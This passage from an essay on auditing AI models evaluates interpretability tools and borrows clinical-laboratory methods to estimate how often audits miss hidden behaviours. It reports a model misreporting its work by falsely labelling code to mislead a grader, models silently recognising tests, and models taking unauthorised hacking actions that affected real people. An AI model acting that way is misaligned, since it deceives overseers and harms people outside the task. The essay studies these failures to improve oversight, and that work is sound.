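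The predictor was not allowed to edit the prompt or alter the activations, because it could then have run the experiment instead of predicting its result. The table gives scores for the claims about Gemma. A score is the chance that the predictor gives a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Available to the predictor | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
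|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two made Gemini clearly worse. The results for Qwen3-8B were similar, with and without written reasoning. Allowing more or fewer tool calls changed Opus's scores by at most 0.012, and an overnight search for better prompts and settings did not help either. A lack of skill with the tools is an unlikely explanation, because Karvonen also led the work on activation oracles and the three other authors helped develop NLAs.

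The tools did change the predictors' answers. With the NLA, Opus changed its verdict on 16% of true claims and 10% of false ones, mostly to say that the edit would have no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, so the changes roughly cancelled out.

One true claim concerned a prompt where Gemma had to call a tool about a channel on the streaming site Twitch, although the user had not named one. Gemma filled in "xqc", which appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xQc is one, so the predictor concluded that Gemma had recalled a famous streamer and that changing the default would not matter. In fact, Gemma had copied the default. Without the NLA, the predictor had answered correctly.

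The descriptions usually mentioned both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that caused it, but almost never said that one caused the other. A judge found an explicit statement of the cause in only three of 479 true claims. Weaker clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but they added almost nothing to what the predictor could learn from the conversation.

Another way to learn why a model did something is to ask it. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to predict how edits would change its own behaviour, and it became about as accurate as Opus. But Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the same data about Qwen, did equally well, so the result is no evidence that Qwen was using knowledge of itself that an outsider lacks.

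### Comparison with planted behaviours

All three tools had done better on planted behaviours. When Anthropic introduced activation oracles, it reported state-of-the-art performance on auditing tasks such as recovering secret knowledge fine-tuned into a model. The table compares results on planted behaviours with the change each tool made to Opus's score on unplanted ones.

| Tool | Planted behaviours | Unplanted behaviours |
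|---|---|---|
| Activation oracles | Identified the behaviour in 41.1% of attempts in *The Model Organism Lottery* | −0.004 |
| Sparse autoencoders | Scored above the noise floor on 1 of 12 models in the same study | −0.002 |
| NLAs | Outperformed baseline methods on a model with a hidden objective | −0.006 |

Activation oracles did far better than sparse autoencoders on the planted behaviours, but the tools performed about the same on the unplanted ones, where none was useful.

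Karvonen and colleagues suggest a reason. On planted behaviours, the tools can pick up the traces that narrow fine-tuning leaves in the activations. To find the secret word of a Taboo model, for example, an auditor can look for concepts that are active just before the model replies but appear nowhere in the conversation. An unplanted behaviour may produce no such anomaly. Here the cause was a feature of the prompt, like the names `max` and `min`, which the predictor already had. They consider it unclear whether success on planted behaviours carries over to unplanted ones.

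The comparison supports this doubt but cannot settle it, because the tests differed in task as well as in the origin of the behaviour. In the planted tests, the tools had to help discover an unknown behaviour, whereas in CHIVE the behaviour was known and the predictor had to judge one proposed cause. A tool could be good at discovery but useless for judging causes. Running the CHIVE test on model organisms would show whether the task or the origin of the behaviour explains the results. If the tools also failed there, the task would be the likely reason.

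Tools that use a model's internals also helped less with planted behaviours than the contrast suggests. Karvonen and colleagues cite AuditBench as one of the studies in which these tools clearly helped, but averaged over its 56 models, the tools made almost no difference to the investigator's success.

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their test is only a stand-in for real audits, since anyone who can run the model can try the edit. Auditors most need internal tools for questions that no such experiment can answer, such as whether a model silently recognised a test. Karvonen and colleagues consider failure on the easier questions a bad sign for the harder ones. That is reasonable if both kinds of question depend on the same information in the activations, but a model's belief that it is being tested could be easier to read than the cause of a coding error.

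### Finds in released and pre-release models

*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) says that methods developed during Anthropic's hidden-objective game "informed future production audits", but it does not name the methods or report what they found. The statement shows that Anthropic used the methods but does not show whether they worked.

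*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of NLAs on the type of model used in the game. Anthropic also used NLAs in audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 describes further analyses of a model's internals. The table covers the main findings from both documents.

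| Model | Finding | Confirmation | Could anyone notice a miss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, early versions | It answered English prompts in other languages because it took the user for a foreign speaker | Faulty training data that would teach this | Yes, the wrong language is visible |
| Opus 4.6 | It ignored a tool's wrong answer because it had already worked out its own | A second method for tracing internal causes | Yes, by comparing answers with the tool's output |
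| Mythos Preview | It silently planned to mislead a grader | Its code contained a false label | The label, yes; the plan, no |
| Opus 4.6 | It silently recognised tests | The readings changed as expected when the prompts became more realistic | No |
| Mythos 5 | It silently took account of being graded | Suppressing this awareness changed how it communicated in coding tasks | No |

The first finding has the best confirmation. For instance, NLA descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model replied in Russian. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect that someone had translated training prompts into English but left the answers untranslated. They then found training data that matched. The data exist whether or not the NLA works, so they are independent evidence. However, nobody reports retraining the model without them to confirm that they caused the behaviour.

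In the second case, testers had rigged a calculator to return 492 for a problem whose answer is 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The NLA descriptions indicated that it had computed 491 before it called the tool. An attribution graph, which estimates how internal features influence an answer, supported this finding. But this method also relies on activations, so it might share some of the NLA's errors.

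The evidence about Mythos Preview is stronger for what the model did than for why it did it. The model was told not to use macros but used one anyway, and added the label `No_macro_used=True`. Anyone can check that the label is false. The plan to mislead a grader appears only in the NLA's descriptions, which also contain invented details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found supporting evidence in a toy problem with Opus 4.6. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt indicated that even numbers earned a reward, and the model almost always gave an even one. They edited the NLA's description to say that even numbers earned a penalty, then turned the edit into a change in the activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. This shows that NLA descriptions can capture something that affects behaviour, but the experiment used a different model and a much simpler task.

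Nobody can observe directly whether a model believes it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked that the NLA reported this belief more often in tests than in ordinary use. It flagged only 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing tests. Such a check can show that readings track the right thing on average, but not whether the reading for a particular conversation is correct. *Would This Change Your Answer?* notes that the system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and Mythos 5 also apply internal tools to such questions, and mostly hedge the results.

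In the first two cases, people noticed the odd behaviour before they used the NLA, which then helped explain it. They might have found the explanation without a tool. Karvonen and colleagues gave two older Claude models a description of each behaviour and asked for five possible causes. For the ignored calculator, both models listed the right cause first in every attempt. For the language switching, one model listed it among its first three guesses in all ten attempts, and the other did so in six. However, the people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers and may have included hints.

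Independent checks may become harder to find. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic increasingly uses internal tools to investigate incidents, and that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. When a model writes out less of its reasoning, auditors have less text to compare with their readings of its activations.

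### Misses that came to light

Auditors sometimes discover cases they missed when someone searches again. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and identified three incidents. While gathering transcripts for METR, an outside evaluation organisation, staff found a fourth incident in a set of transcripts that the search had left out.

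Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. It first filtered them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

The four incidents served as known-answer controls that nobody had planted. Finding all four is encouraging, but a search that finds only 47% of incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). The incidents also all happened in tests built by the same company, so finding them is weak evidence of how well the search would find other kinds of incidents.

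Outside testers can also reveal what a developer's audit missed, including how often a model acts on a known tendency. The UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access, and in 9 of 43 runs the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic attributes this incident and the earlier ones partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. Earlier system cards had described both tendencies, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). If so, the institute's test confirmed tendencies that Anthropic had already found, but the June system card had said only that Mythos 5 "sometimes" took reckless or destructive actions.

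### Why confirmed finds do not give a miss rate

A confirmed finding shows that a method can detect a behaviour in an ordinary network, but not how many others it missed. Six confirmed findings could be six out of seven, a miss rate of 14%, or six out of sixty, a miss rate of 90%. Collecting more findings does not settle the miss rate unless the total number of behaviours is also known, as it is when researchers plant them. For example, when Anthropic tested whether its pre-release audit could catch models trained to sabotage the company openly, any such model the audit failed to catch would have counted as a miss.

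Auditors usually run the slow experiment only when a method has reported something. To estimate the miss rate, they also have to run it on a random sample of cases where the method reported nothing.

Suppose an auditor has 1,000 conversations in which the user states an opinion before asking a question, and wants to know in which ones the opinion changed the model's answer. An audit method flags 50. The auditor deletes the opinion from each of these, generates new answers, and confirms 40. The auditor then does the same for 95 of the 950 unflagged conversations, chosen at random, and finds that the opinion mattered in five. That suggests about 50 missed cases among the 950, so the method found 40 of about 90 cases and missed about 56%. With only five cases in the sample, the true miss rate could be from about 30% to 75%. Checking only the flagged conversations would have shown that 40 of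 the 50 flags were right, but not how many cases the method missed.

This check works because the auditor knows what to delete and can see the effect. It would not work well for a hidden loyalty that appears only in rare circumstances, because a random sample of conversations would probably include none of those circumstances. And no experiment establishes, for each conversation, whether a model silently believes it is being tested.

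## Correct, limit or withhold the result

When a control behaves differently from ordinary networks, or nobody has been able to compare the two, an auditor can correct the result, limit the claim based on it, or withhold the result. Laboratories have rules for correcting results, and causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect, has a rule for adjusting results from one population to apply to another.

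### When a laboratory may correct for a material

In *IFCC working group recommendations for correction of bias caused by non-commutability* (2020), Camara, Miller and colleagues advise manufacturers to use a commutable reference material when one is available. If none is, a manufacturer can use a non-commutable material and correct for the bias it causes. Miller gives an example with a bias of 15%. The manufacturer uses the reference material to assign a value to its working calibrator, which it then uses to assign a value to the calibrators it sells. Laboratories use those calibrators to measure patients' samples, so an error at the first step carries through to patients' results.

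| | Commutable material | 15% bias, no correction | 15% bias, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference material | 77.2 | 77.2 | 77.2 |
| Working calibrator | 81.4 | 93.6 | 93.6, corrected to 81.4 |
| Calibrator sold to laboratories | 83.8 | 96.4 | 83.8 |
| Patient's sample | 64.3 | 73.9 | 64.3 |

To find the size of the bias, the manufacturer needs a second method for which the material is commutable, preferably a reference method. The manufacturer measures the material and a set of patients' samples with both methods, as in a commutability study.

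The manufacturer has to know the bias precisely enough for the corrected results to be usable. Theodorsson explains that the manufacturer also has to include the correction's uncertainty in the calibrator's uncertainty. Suppose a patient's result has an uncertainty of 3% and the correction adds an independent 2%. The total is √(3² + 2²), or about 3.6%. If doctors need an uncertainty of at most 3.5%, the result is too uncertain to use even though the correction has removed the bias.

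The bias must also stay constant. If a new batch of reagents reduced it from 15% to 5% and the manufacturer kept dividing by 1.15, the patient's result would be 58.7, which is 8.7% too low. Without the correction, it would be only 5% too high. The bias can change because the material ages or because the manufacturer changes its reagents, calibrators or instruments. Miller points out that the size of a bias does not indicate how stable it is, so a large, constant bias may be easier to correct than a small one that drifts. Camara and colleagues ask manufacturers to recheck these conditions periodically, but Miller noted in 2019 that rechecking commutability was not current practice.

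The correction applies only to one material with one method. Miller explains in Clinical Chemistry's podcast that the maker of the method is responsible for the correction, because only the maker knows the steps in its own calibration and can change them.

A correction of this kind does not repair a fault in the method. Wise, Cavalier and colleagues (2025), in *Commutability assessment of new standard reference materials (SRMs)*, tested a serum rich in vitamin D2, which some people take as a supplement. The serum was commutable for three of 17 tests that rely on a binding reagent and non-commutable for seven, and the other seven results were inconclusive. Several of the tests for which it was non-commutable measured D2 more than 30% too low. Wise and colleagues conclude that the serum probably behaves like patients' samples and that the tests are at fault. Correcting for the serum would not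 help patients who take D2, because the tests would still read their samples too low.

### Calibrators made for one method

The calibrators a manufacturer sells with its own test do not have to be commutable with other tests. Miller and colleagues explain that the manufacturer can set their stated values to cancel a known, constant bias.

Suppose a calibrator contains 100 units of a protein, but processing has changed it so that one company's instrument responds to it as it would to a patient's sample with 120 units. The company labels it 120, so its customers get correct results for their patients. A rival's instrument responds to the same calibrator as if it contained 100 units. A laboratory that calibrated the rival's instrument with the label value of 120 would report every patient's result 20% too high. Replacing a manufacturer's calibrator with a certified reference material is also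 risky. According to Theodorsson, a laboratory that does this takes over responsibility for validating the test.

Some other calibrators need not be commutable either. Miller, Greenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Guidance on Which Calibrators in a Metrologically Traceable Calibration Hierarchy*, explain that the requirement depends on a calibrator's place in the calibration chain. For example, a pure substance at the top is exempt because laboratories measure it with methods they cannot use on patients' samples.

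An auditor can make similar exceptions. If a probe's developer supplies a test model and the score the probe should give on it, other auditors can use the model to check that their copy of the probe works. They should not use it to compare the probe with other methods, because the developer chose the expected score for that probe alone. An auditor who uses a compiled network only to check a method's code for errors does not need the network to behave like an ordinary one.

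### Correcting an audit result

In the earlier invented study of deference, the probe's log-odds exceeded the questioning agent's by 1.4 on the control and by 0.2 on ordinary networks. If the auditor subtracted 1.4 from the probe's log-odds to match the agent on the control, they would be 1.2 too low on ordinary networks. Where the agent reported deference in 30% of conversations, the adjusted probe would give about 11%. Adding 1.2 back would return the average to 30%, with a range of 24% to 37% because the correction is uncertain.

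That range applies to the average over many networks. The difference between the two methods also varies from network to network, with a standard deviation of 0.6 in the example, and the correction does not reduce this variation. Among networks on which the agent reports 30%, the corrected probe would give between about 11% and 59% in 95% of cases. The auditor could use the corrected probe to compare large groups of networks but would learn little about a single network.

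The correction also depends on the agent being right about ordinary networks. If no behavioural experiment can confirm that it is, as may be the case for a hidden loyalty, there is no confirmed answer to correct the result towards.

An auditor who has a panel of ordinary networks and a trusted method may not need the control, because they can adjust the probe until it agrees with the trusted method on the panel. Johansen, Weykamp and colleagues (2026) describe a similar solution for tests on whole blood, which is often too unstable to make into a reference material. If no reference material exists, the manufacturer can calibrate its test with patients' blood samples that have been measured by another method.

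A correction is more useful if the auditor plans to use the same control for years, but like the verdict, it holds only for the methods tested. If the auditor replaces the probe with a new method, a smaller study may be enough. In *Demonstrating commutability of an existing certified reference material*, Miller, Deprez and colleagues recommend comparing the new method with one or a few methods for which the material has already passed. These should be about as good as the new method at responding only to the quantity being measured. This comparison isn't possible if the control has failed with every earlier method.

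### Reweighting results from several kinds of control

An auditor may have a different success rate on each of several kinds of test model. If the ordinary networks include the same kinds in different proportions, the auditor can reweight the results to match those proportions.

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, explain the rule with a medical trial in Los Angeles whose results doctors want to apply in New York, where people are older on average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the treatment works for 60% of younger patients and 30% of older ones. If 70% of people in Los Angeles are younger, it works for 51% of them overall. If only 40% of New Yorkers are younger, it should work for 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 30% = 42% of New Yorkers. In general,

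rate in the target = Σ (rate given z) × (target's share of z),

where z is the characteristic that differs, such as age group, and the sum runs over all its values.

AuditBench's most successful tool, assisted text completion, shows how much the weights can matter. The results of Sheshadri and colleagues give it an average success rate of 84.6% on the document-trained half of the models and about 31.4% on the demonstration-trained half, or 58.0% overall. The predicted rate for a new set of networks then depends on the mix:

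| Share of networks like the document-trained models (%) | Predicted success (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 31 |
| 25 | 45 |
| 50 | 58 |
| 75 | 71 |
| 100 | 85 |

The published 58% is therefore the prediction for an even mix, which Sheshadri and colleagues chose when they designed the benchmark. The invented release rule described earlier allowed a miss rate of about 26%, so the tool would meet it only if at least 80% of the networks resembled the document-trained models. For a single network, the auditor has to replace this share with an estimate of the probability that the network is of that kind, and may have little basis for the estimate.

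The tool probably scored below even 31% on the half of the demonstration-trained models that had also gone through KTO training, where no tool did much better than plain chat.

### When reweighting gives the wrong answer

The rule works only if z covers every difference that affects the result. In Pearl and Bareinboim's second example, researchers have recorded language skill but not age. Skill doesn't affect the treatment, but it tends to vary with age, which does. If New Yorkers have the same ages as people in Los Angeles and learn the language earlier, the Los Angeles result applies unchanged, and reweighting by skill would introduce an error. If the difference in skill reflects a difference in age, the result may need adjusting. The data on skill look the same in both cases, so the researchers need to know why the cities differ.

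A test model's training method could also be a proxy for another property. Text completion may succeed on document-trained models because many of them repeat their training documents. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it succeeds in 95% of audits on models that repeat their training text and 30% of audits on models that do not. If 84% of the document-trained controls repeat it, the average success rate on those controls is 84.6%. If the ordinary networks also learned their behaviour from documents but only 5% of them repeat the text, an auditor who reweighted by training method would predict about 85%, although the true rate would be about 33%.

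The weights also have to describe the networks during the audit. In Pearl and Bareinboim's third example, the treatment changes a marker in the blood, so the share of patients who had the marker before treatment is the wrong weight. Test recognition poses the same problem, because the audit's own prompts may cause it. An auditor who wanted to use test recognition as z would need to know what share of ordinary networks recognise a test during the audit.

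An ordinary network may resemble neither group of AuditBench models, because nobody prepared data to plant its behaviour. In that case, the sum lacks a term for the tool's success on such networks. Suppose no control represents 40% of the target networks, and the rest are an even mix of AuditBench's two kinds. The tool's success rate on the unrepresented 40% could be anything from 0% to 100%, so its overall rate could be from 35% to 75%. If no control represents any of the target networks, the range is 0% to 100%. Pearl and Bareinboim conclude more generally that if every mechanism might differ between two populations, results from one provide no information about the other.

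### Which claims survive

For the four claims about a method, the table shows what the auditor can claim about ordinary networks after each verdict, within the range of strengths that the study covered.

| Verdict on the control | The method detects the property | Method A beats method B | The method misses a stated share | A clean result means absence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commutable | Probably, unless both methods share a blind spot | Yes for this pair, if both rarely raise false alarms | Only if experiments show that one of the methods is accurate on ordinary networks | Only if the miss rate holds for every likely form of the property and the auditor can estimate how common it is |
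| Inconclusive | Probably, if it holds at both ends of the interval and the methods share no blind spot | Only if A leads at both ends of the interval | No single figure; give a range or collect more data | No |
| Non-commutable | Only if experiments confirm finds on ordinary networks | Not from the control; compare the methods on ordinary networks | Only with a stable correction based on a confirmed method | No |
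| Untested | Only if experiments confirm finds on ordinary networks | Only for the controls | Only for the controls, with a separate figure for each training recipe | No |

Confirmed finds on ordinary networks support the first claim regardless of the verdict on the control. The last row also has an exception for worst-case controls, which still give an upper limit on the miss rate for the forms of the property they contain.

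An inconclusive verdict can still support some claims, because each claim tolerates a different amount of change. Suppose method A leads method B by 10 percentage points on the controls, and the tolerance for change in that lead is 5 points. A study finds that the lead shrinks by 1 to 7 points on ordinary networks. The verdict is inconclusive because the interval includes values above and below 5, but A still leads by at least 3 points.

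Wise and colleagues treated an inconclusive result as probably settled if less than 25% of the interval lay on one side of the tolerance, though they call this figure arbitrary. In the invented study of deference, the tolerance was 0.7 and the interval for five retrained controls ran from 0.66 to 1.74. Less than 4% of the interval lay within the tolerance, so by this rule the recipe is probably non-commutable.

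If no available material passes, Miller and colleagues allow laboratories to reconsider the tolerance, provided the material would still substantially improve agreement between methods and so reduce the risk to patients. If laboratories loosen the tolerance because of limits on the study or the methods, Miller and colleagues ask them to reconsider the material's claimed use as well. An auditor who loosens the tolerance after seeing the results should report both the original and the looser tolerance and make a weaker claim.

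### What to write in the audit report

Miller and colleagues say that the documentation for a commutable material should describe how the laboratory selected, stored and processed the patients' samples, the study design, the tolerance, and enough of the results for a reader to verify the conclusion. It should also identify the exact methods. In an audit, the equivalent details would include the versions of the audited model, the tools and the judge, as well as the prompts and sampling settings.

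The report should also state the assumptions that connect the controls to the audited network. Pearl and Bareinboim observe that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". A warning that results may not generalise is one such threat. An explicit assumption is more useful to readers, such as "we predict a 58% success rate, assuming that half of the target networks resemble document-trained test models", because someone who knows how developers trained those networks can dispute it.

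A paragraph for the invented study of deference might read as follows:

The auditors used a questioning agent and a linear probe to measure deference, the share of conversations in which a model gives in to a user who insists on a wrong answer. The control was a copy of the audited model's previous release, trained by DPO to defer to users, and the agent found deference in 30% of its conversations. The auditors compared it with a panel of 36 ordinary networks from six families, with deference rates from 5% to 60%. Before the study, they set a tolerance of 0.7 in log-odds for how far the difference between the probe and the agent on the control could depart from that on the panel. The difference was 1.2 larger on the control (interval 0.79 to 1.61, allowing for related networks). The control is therefore non-commutable for these two methods, and the auditors do not use it to estimate how many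 cases the probe misses in the audited model. The agent found deference in 14 of 200 conversations with the audited model (7%), a figure that applies only to the kinds of conversation tested.

If the control were commutable, the auditors could also report how the probe compares with the agent on networks with deference rates between 5% and 60%. If the result were inconclusive, they would give the interval and estimate how many more networks or runs they would need for a clear verdict. If they had made no comparison with ordinary networks, they would say so and report the control results separately from their findings about the audited model.
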